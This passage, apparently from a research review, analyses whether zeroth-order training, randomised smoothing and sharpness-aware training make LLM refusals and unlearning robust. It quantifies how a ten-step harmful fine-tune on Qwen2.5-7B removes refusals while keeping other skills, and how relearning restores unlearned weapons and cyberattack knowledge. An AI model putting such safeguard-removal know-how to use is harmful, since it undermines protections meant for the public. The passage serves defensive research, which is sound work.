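Zhang and colleagues first tested the theory on support vector machines (SVMs) and logistic regression, which have convex losses and separate two classes using a weighted sum of features. They took two standard datasets, with 123 and 300 features, and mixed the features at random to make 10,000, so that many settings of the weights would fit equally well. They trained for 10,000 steps with σ between 0.05 and 0.1. ZO training and gradient descent reached similar training loss and test accuracy, but ZO training ended with a smaller trace in every case.

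These runs did not meet the theorem's conditions. With 10,000 weights and L₁ = L₃, σ was 40 to 80 times the theorem's limit, and d⁴ would be 10¹⁶ steps. The SVM loss is not smooth enough either, because its second derivative jumps. ZO training can evidently lower the trace under much looser conditions than the proof requires.

However, the tests cannot show ZO training converging to the flattest of several equally good minima, because in logistic regression all minima have the same trace. If two settings of the weights both minimised the loss but gave different predictions for some training example, their midpoint would have a lower loss, because the loss is strictly convex in the predictions. That is impossible, so all minimisers make the same predictions on the training data, and the trace depends on the weights only through those predictions. The same argument works for the SVM, except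 for examples that lie exactly where the second derivative jumps.

If the two methods ended with different traces, at least one had not reached a minimum. That is consistent with the penalised loss, under which ZO training reduces curvature even though this slightly raises the original loss. But the nonconvex example is then the only one of these tests in which smoothing clearly picks one minimum over another.

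### RoBERTa-large

RoBERTa-large is an older language model that learned to fill in missing words. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on three classification tasks. SST-2 and SST-5 sort film reviews by sentiment into two and five classes, and TREC sorts questions into six topics. They used 32 examples per class, and also ran SST-2 with 256 per class. With both methods, they used all the examples at every step, because the noise from sampling small batches can itself reduce the trace. Training ran for 100,000 steps on the small training sets and 50,000 on the larger one. ZO training used σ = 0.001 or 0.002.

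Computing the exact trace would have taken too long, so the paper estimates it by adding Gaussian noise of scale δ = 0.0001 to the weights 100 times, averaging the change in loss, and multiplying the absolute value of that average by 2/δ².

The trace fell with both methods. In most cases, gradient descent reached a smaller trace, lower training loss and higher test accuracy. Runs with two other random seeds gave consistent results.

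This is a serious problem for the hopeful argument, which depends on ZO training reaching a flatter point than FO training. Gradient descent could not reduce the imbalance at all in the two-layer example, but on a real language model it usually flattened the loss more than ZO training did.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradient descent flattened the loss because its large steps kept it from settling in sharp regions. Gradient descent also fitted the data better, which probably lowered the trace too. The loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With two classes, the curvature of this loss with respect to the model's output is p(1 − p). If p rises from 90% to 99%, the loss falls from 0.105 to 0.010 and the curvature from 0.090 to 0.0099, both roughly tenfold. A model that fits its training data more closely will therefore tend to have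 a smaller trace, whichever method trained it. Comparing the two methods at equal training loss would be fairer, and might favour ZO training.

The estimate of the trace may also have favoured gradient descent. For a single noisy copy, the change in loss depends partly on the gradient, and averaging 100 copies does not fully remove that dependence. The remaining error in the trace is typically about 2,000 times the length of the gradient. Taking the absolute value turns a large error of either sign into a positive trace. The ZO runs usually ended at a higher loss, so they may have had larger gradients and so larger errors.

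It is also unclear whether smoothing caused the fall in the trace under ZO training, because the RoBERTa experiment, unlike the two-layer example, had no run with σ close to zero. Song and colleagues varied σ on a small image classifier with the step size fixed. With σ at 0.001 or below, the trace rose to the limit set by the step size, so smoothing made little difference. With σ at 0.003 or above, the trace stayed well below that limit. The values used on RoBERTa fall between 0.001 and 0.003, and smoothing may start to matter at a different σ in a larger network.

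### A small trace can hide a sharp direction

Even a large fall in the trace would not rule out a direction in which a small weight change does great damage. Suppose that at some minimum one direction has curvature 1,000 and a million others have curvature 0.01. This is an extreme version of the pattern that Arjevani describes. The trace is 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000. If training halves all the small curvatures, the trace falls to 6,000, a cut of 45%. But a shift of 0.1 along the sharp direction still raises the loss by

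½ · 1,000 · 0.1² = 5,

exactly as before.

A random shift of the same length spreads over all the directions. It raises the loss by about 0.000055 before the small curvatures are halved and 0.00003 afterwards. A test with random noise would therefore make the model look almost twice as robust, although the worst shift does as much damage as before.

The effective rank in this example is only 11, so low effective rank, which lets ZO training progress quickly, does not rule out a very sharp direction. The smoothing penalty also only weakly favours flattening that direction first, because the direction contributes just 9% of the trace at the start.

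*More Than Memory Savings* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seems to confuse the two kinds of flatness. It uses ZO training to stop image classifiers forgetting old tasks as they learn new ones. It derives the penalty on the trace, then concludes that ZO training lowers the largest curvature and so limits how much a model can forget. The example above shows that a penalty on the trace does not guarantee a lower largest curvature. Some of the paper's models may have forgotten little because they learned little. With three of the methods tested, ZO training gave about the same accuracy as a baseline with no trained weights.

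First-order training can limit the largest curvature more directly than ZO training. Song and colleagues found that in gradient descent with large steps, the largest curvature levels off near 2/η, whereas in ZO training the trace does. On RoBERTa, gradient descent used η = 0.00005, so it could not settle where any curvature exceeded 40,000. ZO training needed smaller steps, of 0.00001 on SST-2 and 0.000005 on the other tasks. If nearly all the curvature were in one direction, the stability condition would allow up to 2/(3η) there, which is about 67,000 and 133,000 for these step sizes. Gradient descent therefore had the tighter limit on its largest curvature, although neither run necessarily came close to its limit.

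The trace gives some protection, because no curvature is negative at a minimum of the loss, so the largest curvature cannot exceed the sum. But for this bound to guarantee that no shift of 0.1 raises the loss by more than 0.05, the trace would have to be at most 10. In the example, the curvatures of the million nearly flat directions alone add up to 10,000. The sharpness of the worst directions in a real language model therefore has to be measured directly, as in the experiments on Qwen2.5-7B.

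## Qwen2.5-7B: how far refusals survive random and chosen weight changes

*Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured the worst direction on real language models and compared it with random directions and the directions that fine-tuning takes. A revised version appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, as *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026). One of the models was Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7.6 billion weights. The paper tracks several abilities, including coding, mathematics and safety. It tests safety with AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests. A safety score of 0.9 means that the model refuses 90% of them, an ASR of 10%.

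### Three lines through the weights

Each plot in the paper shows the benchmark score s(x + αv) as α grows, moving the weights in a straight line away from their original values x. The plots differ only in how Chen and colleagues choose the direction v.

For the random plots, Chen and colleagues draw every component of v from a standard Gaussian, so α sets the scale of the noise added to each weight. As α grows, the scores stay almost level over a wide range and then collapse. Refusals on AdvBench also have this level region, which the paper calls a basin. Chen and colleagues find that pretraining creates a basin for basic abilities, and that later fine-tuning creates basins inside it for specific abilities, such as safety or mathematics. Enough noise could therefore make a model stop refusing harmful requests while it still writes fluent text.

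A single random line can represent nearly all of them if the curvature is spread over enough directions. The rise in loss along v is proportional to vᵀHv, which has mean Tr H and variance 2 Tr(H²). In the earlier example, with one curvature of 1,000 and a million of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 13% of the mean, so most random lines would look alike and almost none would show the sharp direction.

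The plateau also makes sense for a score that counts refusals. Suppose a model refuses because it scores "I can't" above "Sure" as the start of its answer, by some margin m. Small weight changes affect the margin roughly linearly, so Gaussian noise of scale σ shifts it with standard deviation σ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the margin. If m is two standard deviations at σ = 0.003, the noise reverses 2.3% of such refusals. For the same margin, it reverses about one in a billion at σ = 0.001, where m is six standard deviations, and 16% at σ = 0.006. The average loss may therefore rise steadily over this whole range while the refusal score hardly changes at first.

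For the worst-case plots, Chen and colleagues look for the direction in which a small shift does the most damage. The scores fall immediately along that direction, with no plateau. The linear margin shows how one model can produce both the random and the worst-case plots. A shift directly against g cancels the margin at a length of only m/‖g‖, which in the example is 2 × 0.003 = 0.006, while random noise that reverses 2.3% of the refusals has a length of about 260.

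The last kind of plot follows the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. After only ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, this line is close to the worst direction for safety. Refusals disappear quickly along it, while the model's other skills stay intact. This suits an attacker, who needs a model that can still write code and follow instructions. "Worst direction" therefore has to be defined for a particular ability, since the direction that removes refusals fastest need not damage the others.

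"Close to the worst case" describes the damage, and the angle between the fine-tuning direction and the worst direction could still be large. Two random directions in 7.6 billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00001. If a fine-tuning direction had a cosine of 0.05 with the worst one, a shift of length 0.071 would move the weights 0.0036 along the worst direction. A random shift of the same length would typically move them less than 0.000001 along it. Fine-tuning can therefore do far more harm than a random shift without pointing almost exactly in the worst direction.

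### How wide is the plateau?

Chen and colleagues give two figures for the noise, 0.01 and 0.003 per weight, and do not explain how the two are related. A third figure, 0.03, appears once. The three figures cannot all mark the edge of the same plateau, because the coding score in the paper's results is zero by α = 0.006.

The two main figures may differ because the basins are nested, with basic abilities surviving noise of 0.01 and specific skills surviving only about 0.003. This is a guess, and 0.003 is the safer figure to use for refusals. It also matches the paper's noise length of 250.99, which is 0.003 times the square root of seven billion. Using the model's full 7.6 billion weights gives a length of about 262.

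When Dailey and colleagues tuned the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B on Sudoku with evolution strategies, noise of 0.001 came to hurt its new skill badly. A model can evidently have a wide plateau for old abilities and a narrow one for new abilities. Safety training usually comes late in a model's development, so a developer would need to measure the plateau for refusals separately.

### From random noise to a guarantee

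A wide plateau under random noise does imply some protection against chosen changes. Chen and colleagues derive the amount from randomised smoothing. Their bound concerns the average score of a model that runs with noise in its weights,

S(x) = E[s(x + σu)],

where s is any score between 0 and 1. If S(x) = p, then after any shift δ,

S(x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

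The proof compares two clouds of noisy weights, one centred on x and the other on x + δ. Some points y are likelier in the second cloud than in the first. The ratio of the two densities is

r(y) = exp[(y − x)·δ/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)],

which depends only on how far y lies from x in the direction of δ. Call that distance t. The further along δ a point lies, the more the shift raises its share of the cloud.

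To make the score fall as much as possible, an adversary would put all the good weights where the shift removes the most probability. That means a score of 1 wherever t is below some cutoff c, and 0 beyond it. Call this worst-case score h. In the first cloud, t is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so h has average p if c = σΦ⁻¹(p). In the second cloud, t has mean ‖δ‖. The average of h there is

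Φ((c − ‖δ‖)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

No other score s with the same p can do worse than h after the shift. To show this, let r₀ be the density ratio r at the cutoff. Both s − h and r − r₀ are at most zero before the cutoff and at least zero beyond it, so (s − h)r ≥ (s − h)r₀ everywhere. When we average over the first cloud, the left side becomes the average of s after the shift minus that of h, and the right side becomes r₀(p − p) = 0. The average of s after the shift is therefore at least that of h.

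The bound doesn't assume convexity or smoothness, and it applies directly to a score like the refusal rate. It is the best possible bound given only p and σ, because h is itself a possible score. The linear margin from the earlier example has the same form as h, with refusals on one side of a flat boundary and compliance on the other.

### The guarantee in numbers

Suppose Qwen2.5-7B refuses 90% of harmful requests, on average, under noise of σ = 0.003. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the noisy model still refuses at least 83% after any shift of length 0.001, and at least 73% after a shift of 0.002. The bound falls to 50% when

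‖δ‖ = 1.28 × 0.003 ≈ 0.0038.

At a length of 0.01 it guarantees only 2%.

The random noise is about 68,000 times longer than 0.0038. This ratio is √d/Φ⁻¹(p), which does not depend on σ, so a wider plateau leaves it unchanged. The ratio grows as √d because extra weights lengthen the noise without widening its spread along any fixed direction. At the same p, it would be about 8,800 for a model with 127 million weights and about 206,000 for one with 70 billion. A bigger model may therefore look more robust by the length of the noise it tolerates, even though the guarantee against a chosen shift does not improve.

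Chen and colleagues also measured how far real fine-tuning moves the weights. The table below includes distances from one run on AdvBench and two on Alpaca, a dataset of mostly harmless instructions and answers. The last column divides each distance by √d to give a typical change per weight.

| Weight change | Length | Typical change per weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shift at which the bound reaches 50% | 0.0038 | 0.00000004 |
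| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 | 0.0000008 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, shorter distance | 0.25 | 0.000003 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, longer distance | 3.14 | 0.00004 |
| Random noise with σ = 0.003 | about 262 | 0.003 |

The harmful run moved the weights about 18 times the distance at which the bound reaches 50%. For a shift that long, the guaranteed refusal rate is practically zero. Yet the shift is about 3,700 times shorter than noise that the model tolerates.

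The uncertainty about the plateau does not change this result. With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.9, the bound would reach 50% at a distance of 0.013. Even σ = 0.03 would give only 0.038, about half the distance of the harmful run. It is also hard to believe that a model whose coding fails at σ = 0.006 would still refuse reliably at σ = 0.03. Zeroth-order training of language models typically uses σ = 0.001. If a model trained that way refused 90% of requests under its training noise, the distance would be 0.0013.

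A higher refusal rate hardly helps either. At p = 0.999 and σ = 0.003, the length rises from 0.0038 to 0.0093. To cover the harmful run at this σ, the noisy model would have to fail on fewer than one request in 10¹²³, too low a rate to check by sampling. Raising σ to about 0.055 would also cover the run, but weights in models of this kind are often only a few hundredths in size, so the noise would be larger than many of them.

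Distance alone also doesn't separate harmful fine-tuning from benign fine-tuning. The two benign runs on Alpaca moved the weights 3.5 and 44 times as far as the harmful run on AdvBench, so a cap on total distance low enough to stop this attack would also block ordinary customisation. The training method matters too, since evolution strategies moved the weights a long way but did fairly little harm.

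Rounding is another example, and a rough calculation gives the length of its errors. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can store a weight near 0.02 only to the nearest 0.00012 or so. The typical error is then 0.000035, which over 7.6 billion weights gives a length of about 3. Converting a model from 32 to 16 bits could therefore move its weights about 40 times as far as the harmful run did. For a 4-bit format with evenly spaced values between −0.06 and 0.06, the same calculation gives an error of 0.0023 per weight and a length of about 200. That is close to the edge of the plateau, so 4-bit rounding might begin to do damage even if its errors behaved like random noise.

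### Who adds the noise

A more basic limitation than the guarantee's short reach is that it covers only the average score of a model whose weights get fresh random noise on each run. Someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them and run the model without noise. The bound does not apply to that single set of weights, because one point has no effect on an average over a continuous distribution.

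The two scores can be very different, as they were in the middle of the ring-shaped landscape of Lehman and colleagues. Similarly, most noisy copies of a model might in principle refuse a request that the noiseless model answers. An attacker would only have to find such a model and run it without noise. The claim in Chen (2026) that the size of the basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning therefore holds for the noisy model, but needs a further assumption to apply to the noiseless model that an attacker would use.

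The bound suits some other problems better than it suits refusals. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal et al., 2022) uses a bound from the same family to protect watermarks, which are hidden behaviours that a developer plants in a network to recognise a stolen copy. The method guarantees that a watermark survives any weight change below a certain length. A developer who obtains the suspect weights can add the noise and measure the average response without the thief's cooperation. With refusals, the person running the final model wants to remove them, and so has no reason to add the noise.

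A company that offers fine-tuning as a service, unlike one that publishes its weights, keeps the model on its own machines. It can therefore add noise at every request and limit how far a customer's training moves the weights, and the bound would then apply to the model that people use. But the company would have to hold the shift below about 0.0038 to keep even a 50% guarantee. The shorter Alpaca run moved the weights 65 times that far, so customers would be able to customise the model very little.

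The formula describes the worst model compatible with one measured number. Real models may do much better, so these results don't prove that refusals are fragile. For example, a model that refuses 90% of requests at every setting of its weights also has a p of 0.9. No shift would lower its refusal rate, yet the bound would still fall to 50% at a shift of 0.0038.

There is also reason to expect the observed shift to be longer than the worst case, which assumes that a single shift defeats all the refusals together. If each of 500 requests depended on a separate direction, at right angles to all the others, a shift would have to move along every one of them. It would then be √500, or about 22, times as long, at 0.086 instead of 0.0038. This is close to the observed 0.071, but probably by coincidence. Refusals of different requests very likely share some directions, because the effect of fine-tuning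 on a few harmful examples spreads to other requests.

The evidence for fragility is the fine-tuning run, which found a damaging shift of length 0.071 in ten steps. That length is an upper limit on the distance an attacker needs. Shorter damaging shifts may exist, since an ordinary optimiser reduces the loss without minimising the distance moved.

### Adding noise throughout pretraining

Widening the plateau would increase both the tolerance to noise and the length covered by the guarantee. Chen and colleagues tried this with what they call a Gaussian-augmented optimiser, which applies randomised smoothing during training and computes gradients by backpropagation at noisy weights.

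The test used GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model design, with 127 million weights and σ = 0.01. That σ is ten times the usual value in zeroth-order fine-tuning, and the noise was present during pretraining. A developer who smooths only the safety training has far fewer steps to reshape the loss.

Chen and colleagues report that such training can make the basins about five times as wide. When they fine-tuned the noise-trained model on new data, it also lost less of what it had learned before than an ordinarily trained model did. This is encouraging for people who want to adapt a model to a harmless task without losing its earlier abilities. It suggests that smoothing can help an ability survive directed changes as well as noise, at least when the changes aren't aimed at that ability.

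The paper uses different units for noise and fine-tuning when it compares them on GPT-2. It measures noise in units of 0.001 per weight and fine-tuning distance in units of √d × 0.00001, where d is the number of weights. For 127 million weights, one unit of noise has length 11.3 and one unit of fine-tuning distance has length 0.11. The same number therefore represents a length 100 times greater on the noise scale than on the fine-tuning scale.

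Larger weights could account for part of the improvement. GPT-2 rescales its intermediate values to a standard size, so some groups of weights can grow together with almost no effect on the output. Noise of a fixed size then matters less, so training under noise could favour larger weights. Adam makes steps of roughly fixed size, so fine-tuning would also change larger weights by a smaller fraction. The model would then forget less at the same learning rate, but raising the learning rate could cancel the benefit. Comparing the models after shifts of equal size relative to their weights could rule out this explanation.

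Even a real reduction in forgetting would not amount to tamper resistance. Fine-tuning on harmless data damages old abilities only where the new task happens to need the same weights, and a loss that is flatter on average reduces this damage. A removal attack trains the model to stop refusing, so its gradient keeps pointing towards whatever refusals are left. Flattening the loss in most directions may change little in the directions that remove refusals, just as lowering the trace can leave the largest curvature almost unchanged.

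An attacker can also choose how long to train. If smoothing did make every damaging path five times as long, including the worst, a ten-step attack on Qwen2.5-7B would need about fifty steps at the same learning rate, or ten steps at five times the learning rate if training stayed stable. The guaranteed distance would also grow fivefold, from 0.0038 to 0.019, but that is only about a quarter of the distance the original attack covered. Testing GPT-2 would not show how much longer the attack would take in practice, because pretraining alone does not teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

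## Unlearning with gradient-based smoothing and sharpness-aware training

When Chen and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 under noise, the model forgot less during later fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning was not meant to undo anything. Unlearning is a harder test of smoothing. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) used backpropagation to train language models to lose chosen knowledge, then tried to restore it by fine-tuning on a few of the forgotten examples.

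### Training against the attacker's next step

Unlearning usually combines two losses. The forget loss is low when the model no longer produces the unwanted material, and the retain loss is low when the model still does well on everything else. Ordinary unlearning minimises a weighted sum of the two at the current weights x, without constraining either loss at nearby weights.

Fan and colleagues treat relearning as an opponent who shifts the weights by δ, up to some length R, so as to raise the forget loss as much as possible. With f for the forget loss and γ for the weight on the retain loss, the training problem is

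min over x of { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ R of f(x + δ) + γ · (retain loss at x) }.

The idea comes from adversarial training, in which a developer trains a classifier on the most damaging small changes to its inputs. Here the changes are to the weights.

Finding the exact worst δ would require a search over billions of dimensions at every step, so SAM estimates it from the slope. For small R,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + δ·∇f(x).

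Of all vectors with length R, the one that points along the gradient gives the largest dot product. The estimated worst shift is therefore

δ* = R ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖.

Strictly, δ* changes whenever x does, but SAM ignores this and holds δ* fixed while differentiating. The update is then

x ← x − η [∇f(x + δ*) + γ ∇(retain loss)(x)].

The optimiser computes the forget gradient, moves along it to the estimated worst weights, and computes the forget gradient again there. It then restores the original weights and updates them using the second forget gradient and the retain gradient.

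Expanding the second gradient shows what SAM favours:

∇f(x + δ*) ≈ ∇f(x) + R H∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖,

where H is the Hessian of f. The last term is the gradient of R‖∇f(x)‖, so SAM approximately minimises f(x) + R‖∇f(x)‖. It prefers weights where the forget loss is low and also has a gentle slope.

This should slow relearning. In the simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, f is the ordinary training loss on the forget text with its sign reversed. An attacker who fine-tunes on the same text with plain gradient descent starts by moving exactly along δ*, so their first steps achieve little if the slope is gentle. The benefit is smaller against Adam, which rescales its steps to a roughly fixed size.

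Many of the experiments use negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of the forget text relative to the original model. For a single example, NPO's gradient has the same direction as gradient ascent's but shrinks as the model forgets. SAM's shift therefore still resembles the attacker's first step.

### The worst nearby change and the average one

Fan and colleagues also tried randomised smoothing (RS), which replaces the maximum in their problem with the average E[f(x + σu)]. They estimated this average from three noise samples per step.

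SAM perturbs the weights by a length R in a single direction. Gaussian noise of the same length spreads over billions of directions, so it moves the weights very little in the direction that SAM trains against.

A relearning attack is much closer to the worst-case weight change than to the average one, since the attacker follows a gradient that leads back to the forgotten material. *SAUL* (2026), a later unlearning method, likewise defines its worst case as the nearby weight change that most favours recovery. But SAM prepares the model for only one step of limited length, and an attacker can take many steps.

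Fine-tuning on unrelated data falls between the two cases, so average flatness might predict its effects better.

### Results on WMDP and MUSE

Fan and colleagues used two benchmarks. WMDP contains multiple-choice questions, each with four answers, on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or mount cyberattacks. A model that has forgotten the material should therefore score about 25%. MUSE tests whether a model has forgotten particular books or news articles.

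On these benchmarks, SAM and the other smoothing methods consistently made unlearning more resistant to relearning. They also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to draw out forbidden answers without changing the weights.

The improvement with RS supports the hopeful argument more directly than the improvement with SAM. RS minimises the same smoothed loss as ZO training, so if smoothing is what protects a ZO-trained model, training with RS at the same σ should give about as much protection. If the ZO model resisted relearning better than the RS model, its noisy steps or how far its weights moved would be more likely explanations than smoothing. SAM is a weaker control because it trains against a different set of nearby weights, so it could succeed even if average-case smoothing were useless.

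RS does not exactly match ZO training either. In the problem above, RS smooths only the forget loss, while a standard ZO step perturbs the weights for the whole training loss. A fair comparison would also need to hold σ and the amount of forgetting equal, which matters for the later comparison of SAM, RS and ZO training.

SAM needs two forget gradients and one retain gradient per step, where ordinary unlearning needs one of each. If all the batches are the same size, SAM takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary unlearning, and RS with three noise samples takes about twice as much. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), NPO with SAM is about as robust as TAR and takes far less computation. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, each of which is itself a short training run.

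### Random noise in the representations

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) adds Gaussian noise to the internal representations at one layer rather than smoothing over the weights. The noise is added only for retain data and only in a frozen copy of the original model, whose outputs then serve as targets for the model being trained.

Adding noise to the retain target need not smooth the loss over the weights. Suppose the retain loss is the squared distance between the new model's representation z and a noisy target z₀ + n, where n has mean zero. The average loss is ‖z − z₀‖² plus a constant, so the average gradient is the same as without noise. The noise makes individual steps more erratic but does not penalise curvature in the weights.

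Dang and colleagues use "robustness" to mean that an unlearned model still answers harmless questions well when those questions contain a word from the forget data. This too is different from resistance to relearning. They tested it by replacing one wrong answer in each question from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with "SARS-CoV-2". On Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell by an average of 23% with methods that scramble internal representations and 43% with methods like NPO. Adding noise recovered an average of 66% and 52% of the lost accuracy, respectively.

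These results concern users who can only query the model. Dang and colleagues state that their method does not truly erase knowledge, and their main experiments do not include relearning. The results therefore do not show whether weight smoothing protects against removal attacks.

### Longer relearning

A short relearning test can show that a defence slows an attacker, but not that it stops them. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test on Llama-3.1-8B. They unlearned a set of facts, fine-tuned the model on 80% of them for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and tested it on the other 20%. The split was designed so that the 80% reveals little about the 20%, so if accuracy on the 20% recovers, the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

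The table gives the highest accuracy during relearning, after averaging over windows of ten epochs. Accuracy here means the average probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Before unlearning, it was 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 64.0% on the biology questions.

| Unlearning method | Cyber, without SAM | Cyber, with SAM | Biology, without SAM | Biology, with SAM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
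| Gradient ascent | 57.0 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 62.4 |
| NPO | 57.1 | 57.7 | 66.7 | 61.9 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 53.5 | 49.8 | 49.0 |
| RMU + CIR | 50.5 | 49.2 | 47.6 | 33.0 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 47.4 | 58.8 | 48.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2 | 28.5 | 29.7 | 31.4 |

RMU pushes the model's internal representations of the forget text towards a random vector. MLP Breaking makes the outputs of certain layers unrelated to what they were before. CIR removes directions that many different texts share from either method's updates.

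With NPO, the cybersecurity knowledge came back completely whether or not training used SAM. On biology, SAM lowered the recovered accuracy by about five points, but it was still close to its level before unlearning. SAM helped some of the other methods more. With MLP Breaking and CIR, it brought recovered cybersecurity accuracy down to 28.5%, near chance. That is lower than the 31.6% that Xiao and colleagues achieved with their own technique in place of SAM, although they describe SAM's benefits as limited and inconsistent.

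The effect on general ability also varied. The original model scored 65.1% on MMLU. Adding SAM to NPO on cybersecurity lowered the score only from 60.6% to 60.1%. The largest robustness gain in the table, from RMU with CIR on biology, came with a fall in MMLU from 63.7% to 57.2%, so some of the apparent robustness may reflect broader damage to the model.

Two details make the comparison less reliable. Xiao and colleagues stopped each unlearning run once the loss on ordinary Wikipedia text had risen by an amount chosen for each method. On cybersecurity, the rise was 58% for NPO and 10% for NPO with SAM, so the SAM run disturbed the model much less and may have removed less knowledge. Also, all five figures for MLP Breaking with SAM on cybersecurity are identical to those on a third dataset, which covers the dates of historical events. At least one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

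Xiao and colleagues offer a simple model of relearning that may explain why a defence could pass a short test and fail a long one. Suppose unlearning has moved the weights away from a minimum of the attacker's loss. Along a direction where that loss has curvature λ, the share of the movement left after T steps of gradient descent is

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ ≈ e^(−ηλT).

If ηλ = 0.01, relearning reverses 90% of the weight change from unlearning in about 230 steps. Reducing the curvature λ tenfold raises that to about 2,300 steps, so flattening the attacker's loss delays recovery but doesn't prevent it. In practice, recovery can also stall, because the real loss is not quadratic and the attacker's data may lack some of what the model forgot.

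Other tests of SAM also had mixed results. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that more than 100 steps of relearning could reverse NPO on MUSE's news articles, and reported a "catastrophic collapse" when the attack targeted NPO with SAM. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tried SAM while erasing concepts such as Harry Potter from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy after relearning was within about one percentage point of accuracy without SAM. They think this is because their unlearning methods change only a small part of the model, whereas SAM suits methods that update all the weights.

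*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested image classifiers by retraining them on the forgotten images for one epoch. For models first trained with SGD, adding a variant of SAM to one unlearning method reduced the rise in accuracy from 13.1 to 8.3 points at the lowest learning rate. With another method it made almost no difference, and at the highest learning rate the rise was slightly larger with SAM (13.0 points against 12.8). Using the SAM variant for the original training generally made the forgotten images easier to relearn. Flatness introduced before unlearning can evidently help the unwanted behaviour survive.

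Some defences improve resistance to relearning without smoothing. Suslik and colleagues edited the vectors that represent individual words and word fragments. Combined with two existing methods, the edit reduced accuracy after relearning by 31–33% on Llama. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a second model to imitate the outputs of the unlearned one, and finds that it relearns much more slowly, plausibly because it never acquires the knowledge that the first model has but does not express. Smoothing instead has to make knowledge that is already in the weights hard to reach.

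### Different kinds of weight change

A method that resists relearning does not necessarily resist other weight changes equally well. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared NPO and RMU by how much of the forgotten performance returned, so lower scores are better. NPO did better when the fine-tuning data came from the forgotten subject, scoring 0.69 against 0.79 for RMU. But RMU did better after fine-tuning on three unrelated tasks, scoring between 0.32 and 0.36 against 0.53 to 0.70 for NPO. RMU also did better under 4-bit quantization, at 0.29 against 0.36.

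The study found that methods designed for robustness consistently helped even against weight changes they did not target, so smoothing could also help against changes other than relearning. But given the reversal between NPO and RMU, a developer who wants a model to survive both quantization and a removal attack has to test each one.

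## Unlearning with zeroth-order optimisers

Fan and colleagues made unlearning more durable by training against changes to the weights. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the usual unlearning losses and changed only the optimiser. Optimisers that use less information about the loss often produced forgetting that better survived rounding and relearning. ZO training uses the least information of the methods they tried, and its forgetting usually held up better than Adam's, though it isn't clear that smoothing is the reason.

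### Ranking optimisers by information

Lang and colleagues rank optimisers by how much information about the loss each step uses. Sophia ranks highest because it estimates curvature as well as the gradient. Adam uses only the gradient. signSGD and signAdam rank below Adam because they keep only one bit per weight. signSGD uses the sign of each gradient component and moves every weight by the same amount, and signAdam does this with Adam's running average of gradients. ZO training comes last because it uses only loss values.

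In the first test, models unlearned parts of the MUSE benchmark with NPO and were then quantised to 4 bits. Before quantisation, they had forgotten the material to a similar degree. Quantisation restored more of this material in the models unlearned with Sophia than in those unlearned with Adam, and restored the least with signAdam.

Lang and colleagues suggest that an optimiser that copes with imprecise updates will settle at weights that tolerate disturbance. For ZO training, this is the usual smoothing argument. The argument is weaker for the sign methods, because taking the sign of a gradient does not average the loss over nearby weights.

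Models trained with ZO alone forgot less thoroughly than those trained with Adam, so the paper also tests a hybrid that takes N Adam steps, then N ZO steps, and repeats, ending on ZO. N was 50 on MUSE's news articles and 20 elsewhere. The paper compares this to a leader-follower game, with ZO as the leader because durability is the main goal, and Adam as the follower that supplies a good starting point. Changing N to 5 or 100 made little difference. Taking 20 Adam steps for every 10 ZO steps made the forgetting less durable, and reversing that ratio made it slightly less thorough.

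However, the tested model's final updates may not always have been ZO. Lang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one that had retained the most knowledge. Because training alternated between 20-step blocks of Adam and ZO, starting with Adam, every other checkpoint came straight after an Adam block.

### Directions from a sphere

The ZO method in these experiments is AdaZO, an adaptive optimiser designed to reduce the scatter of ZO estimates. Lang and colleagues draw its random directions from a sphere of radius 1, where the methods described so far mostly use a Gaussian. If the perturbation has length r, the two-point estimator then averages to

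E[(f(x + ru) − f(x − ru)) u] / (2r) = ∇B(x) / d,

where B(x) is the average loss over the solid ball of radius r around x. The paper omits the factor 1/d, but this hardly matters to an optimiser that rescales its own steps.

In billions of dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, and Gaussian noise also lies in a thin shell. Spherical and Gaussian perturbations of the same length therefore smooth the loss in nearly the same way. Lang and colleagues chose spherical perturbations to reduce variance, but the reduction is negligible for a large model.

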